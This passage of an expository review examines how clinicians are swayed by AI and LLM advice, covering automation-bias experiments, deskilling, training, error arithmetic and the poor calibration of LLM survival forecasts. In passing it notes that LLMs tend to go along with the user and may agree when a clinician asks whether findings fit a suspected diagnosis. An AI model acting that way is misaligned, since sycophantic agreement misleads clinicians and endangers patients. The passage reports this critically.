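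Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing. An organisation that counted edits would conclude that its doctors were reviewing carefully and would miss 16 wrong expansions.

None of the errors seems to have mattered much. Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the 117 final records written for physicians, and families understood the LLM-assisted documents about as well as the conventional ones. But the study covered only one hospital and 58 drafts, so it could easily have missed a rare but serious error.

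### Time pressure and the pull of a number

A clinician who reads a wrong diagnosis from an AI can accept or reject it. If the AI gives a wrong number, such as a probability of death within a year, the clinician can also shift their own estimate part of the way towards it, perhaps without noticing that it influenced them.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues measured this in pathology in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Their AI was an image-analysis program, but the task has the same structure as estimating a risk. Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with the AI's estimates visible. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images.

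The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but it also led them to replace a correct first estimate with a wrong one at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that Rosbach and colleagues cite from earlier research in other medical fields. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

A simple measure of how far someone moves is the weight of advice:

weight = (F − I) / (A − I)

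I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 70% and the pathologist settles on 55%, the weight is 15/30, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it completely. In the research that Rosbach and colleagues review, people generally move about 30% of the way towards advice, while general practitioners who estimated cancer risk with AI help moved about 54%. In a statistical model of the pathology experiment, the AI's number had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence grew when time was short.

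Moving halfway toward the tool's estimate is often sensible, because if two estimates are independent and about equally good, their average tends to be closer to the truth than either one. But the clinician usually can't tell when the tool's number is badly wrong. If the right answer is 10%, the clinician first says 10% and the tool says 50%, moving halfway gives 30%, which is three times the right answer.

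Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. But experts who were more confident during the AI-assisted round, when they could see the AI's number, relied on it more.

### How far experience protects

The best-known experiment on experience and automation bias predates most research on LLMs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes it in full. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

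| Radiologists | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still misread more than half of the mammograms. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so, as in the Pakistani trial, part of the difference in accuracy may come from losing the help of a right suggestion.

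Older software for mammography produced a different pattern. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on the image. The software raised the share of cancers found by the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered the share found by the six best readers by 14.5 points. Six people is a very small group, but the result suggests that even good clinicians can do worse when they use a tool less accurate than they are.

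The strongest evidence that skill protects against wrong AI advice comes from a dermatology study that Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, nearly 800 people took part, from members of the public to primary care physicians, and the AI explained its reasoning in plain language. For laypeople, the AI's explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong and gave a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than physicians did.

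That seems to conflict with the Pakistani trial, in which physicians lost 14 points, possibly because the trials measured different things. The Pakistani trial compared physicians given flawed advice with colleagues given good advice from a strong model, so the first group could score lower without getting any worse. The physicians' advantage in the dermatology study was also limited, because they deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

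Knowledge of the subject may matter more than years in practice. *Integrating AI into clinical education* cites another study of skin lesions, in which most GPs failed to reject the AI's wrong diagnoses, though GPs with knowledge of dermatology did better. Clinicians often consult LLMs about subjects outside their specialty, and a cardiologist with 25 years' experience may be close to a novice at diagnosing rashes.

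#### Students

Students early in their medical training have little knowledge to protect them from AI errors. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students who had not yet started their main clinical rotations to three groups of 37. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. One group had no explanations, another had correct AI-generated explanations, and the third had misleading ones, which often started from true premises and drew a false conclusion.

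Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, reports that students got 21% of questions right with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. When students in the misleading group were wrong, they had picked the answer the explanation promoted 70% of the time. They therefore chose the promoted answer on about 64% of all questions, compared with about 20% in the control group.

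Wrong explanations clearly did harm, but it is less certain that they hurt more than correct ones help. Guessing on a question with five options gives 20%, so the control group may have been doing little more than guessing. Correct explanations added only two points, which is odd because a student who simply followed them should have done far better. Perhaps the questions were too hard for these students to make use of a correct explanation, in which case the asymmetry would be due more to the difficulty of the test than to AI.

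Other studies found benefits for students. The randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found that students with an LLM diagnosed more accurately than both students without one and the LLM alone. To outperform the LLM, they must have rejected or improved on some of its wrong answers.

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025) gives figures for both effects in one experiment, with 257 medical students and 3,855 decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, explanations help on average when

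6.3p > 4.9(1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above about 44%. Most current tools are well above that on most questions. On average, then, explanations would help students like these. The average is little comfort to a patient whose case is among the wrong ones, though, and it treats all errors as equally serious.

#### Confidence and explanations

The evidence suggests that clinicians do not feel less sure when the tool is wrong. Solan reports that students' confidence, on a three-point scale, averaged 1.42 with no explanation, 1.90 with correct explanations and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students in the misleading group were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

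Clinicians who diagnosed autism with AI support showed a similar pattern. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, participants got 62.5% of diagnoses right when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. They tended to be more confident with the system than without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold. Their confidence was not related to whether the system was right.

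Showing clinicians the tool's reasoning doesn't reliably help either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they were shown deliberately biased AI predictions. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

Similarly, in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, when an LLM gave physicians a biased response, their diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, even when they could see the model's chain of reasoning. The physicians tended to rate the biased responses as neutral or poor, though. They seem to have sensed a problem without being able to work out the right diagnosis, which takes a different skill.

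Clinicians have always faced the same problem with confident colleagues who are mistaken. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians received advice written by humans, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy whichever label it carried.

### Whether routine use erodes skill

If subject knowledge protects against a tool's errors, a tool that weakened this knowledge would make its own errors more dangerous. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible polyps on the screen.

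In colonoscopies done without the AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A drop of six points in three months is large, and there are reasons to doubt that loss of skill explains all of it. The study is observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres were also busier, with 74% more colonoscopies in the later period (1,382, counting those with AI), and tired doctors find fewer polyps. The strongest reason is that the detection rate in the later period was only 25.3% even with the AI switched on. This was lower than the unaided rate before the AI arrived,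 which suggests that something other than skill had changed.

Even if the effect is real, it may not transfer to LLM use. Spotting a polyp on a moving image depends on visual attention, and an endoscopist used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less actively without one. Differential diagnosis relies more on knowledge and reasoning, which may fade more slowly or differently.

Evidence on LLMs is thinner and mostly concerns learners. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, distinguish the deskilling of experienced clinicians from "never skilling", where a trainee doesn't acquire the skill, and "misskilling", where they learn something wrong. They compare these worries with the fear in the 1960s that calculators would ruin pupils' mathematics, which proved unfounded because schools adapted. But they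 add that today's AI, unlike calculators, extends to judgement and interpretation, which are the core of a clinician's expertise.

Ong and colleagues compare the trial by Teng and colleagues with a more encouraging study by Xin and colleagues, which followed 372 senior medical students who used AI tools under the supervision of senior clinicians during 12 months of clinical rotations. Students who engaged more with the tools later reported higher AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. The scores were self-reported in surveys, so they may reflect growing confidence as much as growing ability. The tools were image readers and decision support in the patient record, which differ from a general chatbot.

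Neither study measured how well people diagnose without the tool after months of using it, compared with similar people who did not use it. Until someone settles the question by making that comparison in a trial with LLMs, loss of skill is a reasonable worry with little direct evidence behind it. Clinicians can't tell by introspection whether they are losing skill, because someone who consults the tool on every case never finds out how they would have done alone.

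### What AI training has and hasn't achieved

Training is the standard remedy for automation bias, but there is little evidence that it works. In the Pakistani trial, physicians were still far from immune to flawed advice after a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. The trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse or just as badly.

Related studies don't isolate the effect of training either. All 60 physicians in the randomised trial reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had AI training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that LLM support may bring larger benefits when clinicians also receive AI-literacy training, but the evidence is a comparison between trials with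 different doctors, cases and models, any of which could explain the larger benefits. Even if training raises the adoption rate by helping clinicians get more out of good advice, it may not improve the resistance rate.

The only available figure for error detection after training is discouraging. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites a study by Waldock and colleagues in which medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy, even after specific training. The Chinese trainees scored almost the same, at 55%, but the tests were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

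This makes sense because clinicians need medical knowledge to recognise a particular false statement. A course can teach them that LLMs invent references, leave things out and go along with the user, but not the right dose of every drug or the early signs of every rare disease. General AI training is more likely to work by changing what clinicians do, such as looking up a dose before prescribing it, than by making them better at spotting errors. Researchers have begun to test more specific interventions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of a warning signal with 72 AI-trained physicians.

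To test training better, researchers could randomise physicians to a course or a waiting list, give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice, and record their answers before and after they see it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot course for second-year medical students, says that empirical evaluation of automation bias in early medical training is still limited.

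### From planted errors to everyday practice

Most of these experiments contained far more errors than clinicians would normally see. Half of the answers were wrong in the trainee study, half of the abstracts were false in the German one, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong in the mammography experiment. This matters because the value of a clinician's suspicion depends on how common errors are.

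If the Chinese trainees reviewed 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and their rates held, they would reject 13 of the wrong answers (26%) and 133 of the right ones (14%). Only about one in eleven of the rejected answers would actually be wrong. Of the 854 answers they accepted, 37 would be wrong, so their review would cut the error rate from 5% to 4.3%.

Clinicians might also become less watchful when errors are rare. Dratsch and colleagues built trust with only ten correct suggestions in a row, and a clinician who uses a good tool every day may see hundreds. As models improve, clinicians may therefore be more likely to miss each remaining error, although there will be fewer of them. Several of the experiments used GPT-4o, which is well behind current models.

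Planted errors may also differ in kind from real ones. Teng and colleagues used explanations that were either entirely right or entirely wrong, and acknowledge that this may overstate the effect in practice, where answers are often a mixture. But the false abstracts, misleading explanations and wrong BI-RADS scores all showed clinicians something false, while most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions. Clinicians may well catch fewer omissions than these experiments suggest.

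Written cases leave out much of what a clinician would use to catch an error. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, ask a colleague, repeat a blood test or wait until morning. The Chinese trainees couldn't even open a textbook. The doctors in the children's emergency department had met their patients, and they removed most of the unsupported additions. But real clinics also have interruptions and queues, and the pathology experiment suggests that hurried experts make larger errors when they follow the AI.

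The effect of having no real consequences is harder to judge. Participants in an experiment have less reason to try hard, since no patient will suffer, but they also know someone is checking their answers, which rarely happens in a normal clinic.

Clinicians have used imperfect automatic readings of electrocardiograms for decades, so research on this older technology can help show how often they catch errors. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs and infectious disease consultations, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

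So they caught about three quarters of these errors, a higher rate than in most of the experiments with planted errors. They also had advantages that a clinician with a chatbot often lacks. They could compare the label with the tracing, doctors learn early to read tracings, and the software's mistakes with this rhythm were familiar. Even so, one wrong label in ten led to treatment that the patient didn't need.

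## Which questions to put to the tool: diagnosis compared with prognosis

Clinicians who caught the mislabelled electrocardiograms could compare the software's label with the tracing. Before asking an AI tool a question, a clinician can usually work out in a few seconds whether there will be similar evidence to check the answer against. If there won't be, a different question about the same patient may be safer.

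### Five tests for a question

The most important test of a question is whether the clinician can check the tool's answer against a source or the patient. Product information gives the maximum dose of a drug in kidney failure, and a bedside examination can show whether a patient has the stiff neck expected with a suggested diagnosis. No source or examination can show whether an 84-year-old will be glad a year from now that she had an operation. Checking the answer also has to take less effort than answering the question unaided, or the tool saves no work.

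It also matters how soon an error would show and how serious it would be. If a tool suggests the wrong cream for eczema, the rash will still be there next week. But if it describes a changing mole as harmless, the error may not show until metastatic melanoma appears two years later. By then the clinician will have gone on trusting the tool, and may not connect the outcome with it.

A wrong answer from the tool has less time to cause harm if the clinician can reverse the step taken because of it. A clinician can stop a new blood pressure tablet the next day, but can't undo an amputation or the removal of a ventilator. A reversible step can still cause harm, as when an unnecessary scan leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

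One test is whether the clinician knows the field well enough to notice a wrong answer. This test is awkward because people want help most in the fields they know least. A cardiologist with a question about a rash could ask the tool which guideline covers it and then read the relevant passage, which is safer than asking what to prescribe.

The tool also needs the relevant facts about the patient. One way to check is to imagine sending the same text to a specialist who has never met her. If the specialist would have to ring back to ask how ill she looks or what she wants, the tool lacks those facts too, and it may answer anyway.

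A question can fail one of these tests and still be worth asking. But if the clinician can neither check the answer nor reverse the step that depends on it, the tool's answer shouldn't determine the decision, even if the question passes all the other tests.

### Counting the errors

A simple sum shows when a tool reduces a clinician's errors and when it adds to them:

change in errors = (cases where only the tool is wrong × (1 − resistance rate)) − (cases where only the clinician is wrong × adoption rate)

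The first part counts the cases where the clinician gives up a right answer for the tool's wrong one, and the second counts the cases where the tool corrects the clinician's mistake.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives an invented example of 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 80 cases, only the LLM in 60, and both in 15, so a clinician working without the LLM makes 95 errors. The table applies an adoption rate of 64% and a resistance rate of either 65% or 35%. These rates are rounded from results for physicians answering dermatology questions in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026).

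| Scenario | Errors added | Errors removed | Errors with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance 65%, only the tool wrong in 60 | 60 × 0.35 = 21 | 80 × 0.64 ≈ 51 | about 65 |
| Resistance 35%, only the tool wrong in 60 | 60 × 0.65 = 39 | about 51 | about 83 |
| Resistance 35%, only the tool wrong in 120 | 120 × 0.65 = 78 | about 51 | about 122 |

In the last scenario the clinician would do better without the tool. The tool is wrong in 135 cases, so it is less accurate than the clinician, but that alone doesn't make it harmful. If the clinician resisted 65% of its errors, total errors would still fall from 95 to about 86.

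The break-even point is where the cases in which only the tool is wrong, divided by those in which only the clinician is wrong, equal

adoption rate / (1 − resistance rate).

At 65% resistance this is about 1.8, so the tool could be the only one wrong in up to 146 cases before it did net harm. At 35% resistance the limit is 79. The five tests matter partly because they affect these numbers. A clinician who knows the field or can check the answer will resist more errors, and a tool that lacks the facts will make more errors.

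The 15 cases that the clinician and the tool both get wrong stay wrong in every scenario. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about 7 of the 1,000 cases. Amoei and colleagues chose a higher number to show what happens when the same cases are difficult for both. The calculation treats these 15 cases as unchanged, but they may get worse, because a clinician whose wrong diagnosis matches the tool's has less reason to keep looking.

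The most serious flaw in this calculation is that it ignores severity, counting a missed heart attack and a missed ear infection as one error each. In the first scenario, the tool removes 51 errors and adds 21, so the total falls by 30. Patients are still worse off if the added errors are, on average, more than about 2.4 times as harmful as the removed ones. Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend a separate, stricter limit on shared errors where serious harm is possible.

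The calculation also assumes that the clinician ends up with either their own answer or the tool's, although a disagreement sometimes leads to a third answer that is better than both. It uses one resistance rate for all questions, but the rate is probably much higher for a familiar drug dose than for a rare disease. The counts differ between clinics, so a hospital has to measure its own.

### Why a forecast is harder to check

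Questions about prognosis do badly on most of the five tests. One patient's outcome can't show whether a probability was right, and that outcome may come only years later, after the patient has changed treatment and the developer has replaced the model.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. In the example, a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient whose lungs fail after a stem-cell transplant, so doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. The hospital later retrains the model on records that include such deaths, and the forecast for the next similar patient falls to 0%. The deaths appear to confirm the model's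 forecasts, even if some of the patients would have survived on ECMO.

Conversely, if a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse and the doctors prevent it, the forecast looks like a false alarm. Simply comparing forecasts with later outcomes can therefore make a harmful model look accurate and a helpful one look poor.

Doctors' own forecasts carry the same risk. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 1,431 patients who never woke after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The others died of organ failure or another arrest, and doctors may have limited their treatment. Experts reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if full treatment had continued. At least one expert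 put that chance at 1% or more in 64% of cases, and all the experts reviewing the case did so in 16%.

That doesn't mean that most of these patients would have recovered. A 1% chance is a low threshold, and in 86% of cases every reviewer put the chance below 10%. But in nearly half of the cases the reviewers disagreed about whether the patient met the 1% threshold, and nobody can now find out who was right.

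Waiting before acting on a prognosis reduces the danger. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of severe brain injury, notes that the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours before deciding whether to withdraw treatment. It also cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on the coma scale had a favourable outcome six months later. An LLM can produce a confidently worded prognosis within the first hour, when prognoses are least reliable.

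### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated but bad at ranking patients by risk, or the reverse.

Suppose that 100 patients fall into two groups of 50, and that 5 patients die in the first group and 15 in the second. Three forecasters give each patient a probability of death:

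| Forecaster | Forecast for the first group | Forecast for the second group | Deaths expected | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 20 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| B | 40% | 80% | 60 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well forecasts rank patients by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk of death than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

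The Brier score measures how far the forecasts were from what happened, and lower is better:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for a survivor. B ranks the patients as well as A but predicts three times as many deaths as occur. Its Brier score is twice that of C, which assigns every patient the average risk and so doesn't separate the groups.

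B's ranking would be good enough to decide which patients a doctor should see first on a ward round. But its probabilities would be dangerous in a conversation with a family, or under a rule that withholds treatment from patients whose chance of survival is below a threshold. Most studies of LLM forecasts emphasise AUROC, which can't distinguish A from B.

### How well LLMs forecast

LLMs often rank patients about as well as established methods do. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* describes a study of cardiac arrest patients in which GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.83 for clinical scores. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* reports that the researchers gave the model 16 measurements taken from such scores. GPT-4 therefore combined known predictors about as well as the scores did, but the result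 doesn't show whether it could have found them in a chart. The same review describes a study in which GPT-4 predicted which patients on high-flow oxygen would need a breathing tube. Its AUROC was 0.82, which was similar to that of specialists and higher than the 0.66 for non-specialists.

GPT-4 did even better in *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management*, with an AUROC of 0.89 for death within 90 days. Two models trained specifically for this task scored 0.70 and 0.77 on the same patients. The study included few deaths, however, and GPT-4's lead over the better model could be due to chance.

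Conventional models outperform LLMs in broader comparisons. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tested 15 LLMs on seven prediction tasks, in which they typically did 10% to 20% worse than models trained on patient data. Only one LLM beat the best conventional model, on one measure in one task.

#### Good ranking, poor probabilities

GPT-5's forecasts for patients with bleeding in the brain resembled forecaster B's, except that they were too low. In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 clinical data and brain scans from 175 patients at a Japanese hospital and asked it to estimate each patient's chance of dying there or leaving disabled. This happened to 79% of them. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.85, the same as a model trained on earlier patients from the hospital. The FUNC score, an established clinical score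 for this condition, had an AUROC of 0.80, but the comparison is only approximate because doctors designed the score to predict independence at 90 days.

Matsumoto and colleagues also used a scaled Brier score, where 0 means the predictions are no better than giving every patient the average risk and 1 means they are perfect. The trained model scored 0.23 and GPT-5 scored −0.17, so giving every patient the average risk would have worked better than using GPT-5. GPT-5's confidence interval runs from −0.58 to 0.10, so it could be slightly better than the average, but not much better. The older GPT-4.1 scored 0.13.

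Some of GPT-5's confident errors came from misreading the scan. In one case, it apparently mistook a harmless calcification for blood and predicted a high risk, but the patient left hospital without significant disability. In another, movement had blurred the image of a large brainstem bleed. GPT-5 predicted a low risk, but the patient died.

#### Forecasts that depend on the wording

Rewording a request can change the forecast more than a clinician would expect. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, which cancer patients would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. It predicted death for 69% of patients with one wording and 36% with another, while 16% actually died. The AUROC changed much less, from 0.83 to 0.86.

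A program that always predicted survival would have been right in 84% of cases, compared with 47% for the first wording and 75% for the second. Showing the model five earlier patients and their outcomes reduced its predictions of death to 18% of cases, close to the true rate, but made its ranking worse. Five random patients had much the same effect as five similar ones, so the model probably picked up how rare death was among the examples and learned little from their similarity to the patient.

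GPT-4o was also too pessimistic in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on the first day's notes of intensive care patients with acute kidney failure. It predicted death for 93% of the patients who later died, but predicted survival for only 13% of the survivors. The researchers had balanced the sample so that deaths were much more common than in the original group, where 19% of patients died. At that death rate and with the same accuracy, GPT-4o would predict death for about 880 of every 1,000 patients. Such a prediction would give the doctor almost no new information, because only 20% of those patients would die, compared with 19% of all patients.

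The wording of the question may explain part of this. The tool was asked whether the patient was "at high risk" of dying in hospital, with no definition of high risk, and almost anyone in intensive care with failing kidneys could qualify. A clinician who asks for a forecast in similar words will have the same problem.

Including a risk estimate in the question can also pull the answer towards that estimate. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked Qwen3-8B for the risk that intensive care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They gave the model an earlier risk estimate with each request and varied it while keeping the clinical facts the same. Raising the supplied estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's answer by 26 percentage points on average. Strong evidence of worsening raised the model's estimate by 45 points,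 while equally strong evidence of improvement lowered it by only 26.

Qwen3-8B was barely better than chance at this task, with an AUROC of about 0.55, and a stronger model may be less influenced by the user's own estimate. Leaving that estimate out of the prompt is still sensible.

#### Survival times

The strongest test of a recent commercial model is *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, from Microsoft Research (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked GPT-5.6-Sol how long patients with one of five types of cancer would live, using records from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and the Providence health network. They compared its predictions with those of random survival forests, statistical models that they trained separately for each cancer and institution.

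GPT-5.6-Sol's average error was often close to the trained model's. For lung cancer patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering, its average error was 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for the trained model. In prostate cancer, GPT-5.6-Sol did better, at 5.5 years compared with 6.6. But both models' lung cancer errors, at more than two years, are large for a patient who is deciding whether to stop work.

GPT-5.6-Sol was worse than the trained models at ranking patients in every cancer type at both institutions. It also underestimated survival by more over longer periods, so its errors would tend to discourage the patients with the best prospects. Its forecasts were mostly poorly calibrated. According to the paper's results section, they failed a calibration test for every cancer type, but the discussion makes exceptions for colorectal and prostate cancer at Providence.

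#### Clinicians' own forecasts

A tool does not have to be very accurate to outperform clinicians at prognosis. *Prognostic utility of Palliative Prognostic Index in advanced cancer* describes physicians' predictions of survival as potentially unreliable and too optimistic. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, 51 oncologists estimated life expectancy for written cases of advanced lung cancer. Their estimates were accurate 55% of the time before they saw a forecast attributed to an algorithm, and about 21 percentage points more often afterward.

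That study used fictional patients, so it measured accuracy against a validated prognostic index. The algorithm was also hypothetical. The improvement shows that oncologists, like the pathologists who estimated tumour cells, shift their estimates towards a number they see on the screen.

*A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians, LLMs and a specially trained model on the same 20 intensive care cases. Four clinicians and two LLMs, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each predicted four outcomes, including death in hospital and kidney failure. The clinicians did worse than the trained model in 9 of 16 comparisons and better in 2. The LLMs did worse than it in 5 of 8 and better in 1, but they didn't receive the heart tracings that the clinicians and the trained model had. Both the clinicians and the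 LLMs did better when given the trained model's forecasts. Twenty cases are too few to show whether clinicians or LLMs forecast better.

Four of these studies (Zhan, Zeng, Shah-Mohammadi and López Alcaraz) use versions of the same database, MIMIC, from one Boston hospital. Most of the others tested models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may well give better probabilities, but GPT-5.6-Sol's mostly poor calibration suggests that clinicians shouldn't assume they do.

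### When a validated score should supply the number

A validated score is a formula or points system that researchers have tested on patients other than those they used to build it. If one exists for the outcome, time span and kind of patient in question, clinicians should use it for the numerical estimate. Its calibration is usually known, it always gives the same result for the same inputs, and clinicians can see what went into it.

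Passing a trained model's forecast through an LLM doesn't seem to improve it. When Matsumoto and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the trained model's forecast along with the patient's data, GPT-5's scaled Brier score rose from −0.17 to 0.19, still slightly below the 0.23 that the trained model achieved alone.

An LLM is more useful for gathering the inputs to a prognostic score than for predicting survival itself, because the clinician can check the inputs but not the prediction. The Palliative Prognostic Index, for example, estimates survival in advanced cancer on a scale from 0 to 15, with higher scores indicating shorter survival. Its inputs include how well the patient functions and whether they have edema, breathlessness or delirium. A tool with access to the record can search weeks of notes for each of these and quote the relevant passages. The clinician then checks the passages, examines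 the patient and adds up the points.

Checking matters because LLMs sometimes reverse negative statements. If a nurse wrote that a patient had no delirium and the summary says the patient did, the score will be wrong but look as precise as a correct one.

Scores also have limits. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues note that scores for critically ill patients often have limited accuracy and that hospitals use them mainly for benchmarking. The random survival forests in the cancer study were well calibrated at Memorial Sloan Kettering but mostly not at Providence. A score built decades ago may also be too pessimistic if treatment has improved since.

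Many patients have no suitable score, for instance those with two serious diseases when each score covers only one. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues suggest that LLMs are most useful in these cases. The clinician should ask for a range and specify the outcome, the time span and the treatment the patient will receive. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI in palliative care, similarly favours ranges, or a best, worst and most likely case, over a single figure. An LLM's range may also be badly calibrated, so it can help the clinician prepare for a conversation but shouldn't be the reason for withholding treatment.

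### Three requests compared

The table applies the tests to three requests that a hospital doctor might make in the same week. It leaves out the doctor's knowledge of the field because that varies between doctors.

| | Widening a differential | Confirming a rare diagnosis | Estimating one patient's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the doctor check the answer? | Yes, one suggestion at a time | Often, if there are published criteria or a definitive test | Not from one patient's outcome |
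| When would an error show? | Often within days | Perhaps only when treatment fails | Months or years later, if ever |
| Can the doctor reverse the next step? | Usually, since it is often another test | Depends on the treatment | Not if treatment stops and the patient dies |
| Does the tool have the facts? | Enough to make suggestions | Often not the decisive test result | Rarely all of them |

When a patient has had a fever for three weeks and the usual tests are normal, a doctor can usefully ask the tool what else could explain it, because the suggestions add to the doctor's list without displacing anything on it. A poor suggestion takes a few minutes or a blood test to rule out, and a good one may be the diagnosis. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) describes research in which an LLM outperformed physicians at identifying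 likely diagnoses, including in data from a real emergency room. Models seem to be worse at producing an open list of possible diagnoses than at naming a final one, as the *JAMA Network Open* study found, but they may still suggest something that a tired doctor has missed.

The main risk is that the doctor treats the list as complete. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that a believable suggestion from an AI model can stop clinicians from thinking of rarer conditions. A long list can also lead to many tests, some of which will give false alarms.

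The second request sounds similar but is much riskier. The doctor now suspects a rare disease and asks the tool whether the findings fit. Asking this way can lead the tool to agree, and AHRQ notes that clinicians may scrutinise an answer less when it supports what they already suspect. There is also little training text on rare diseases, and few doctors know them well enough to spot a mistake.

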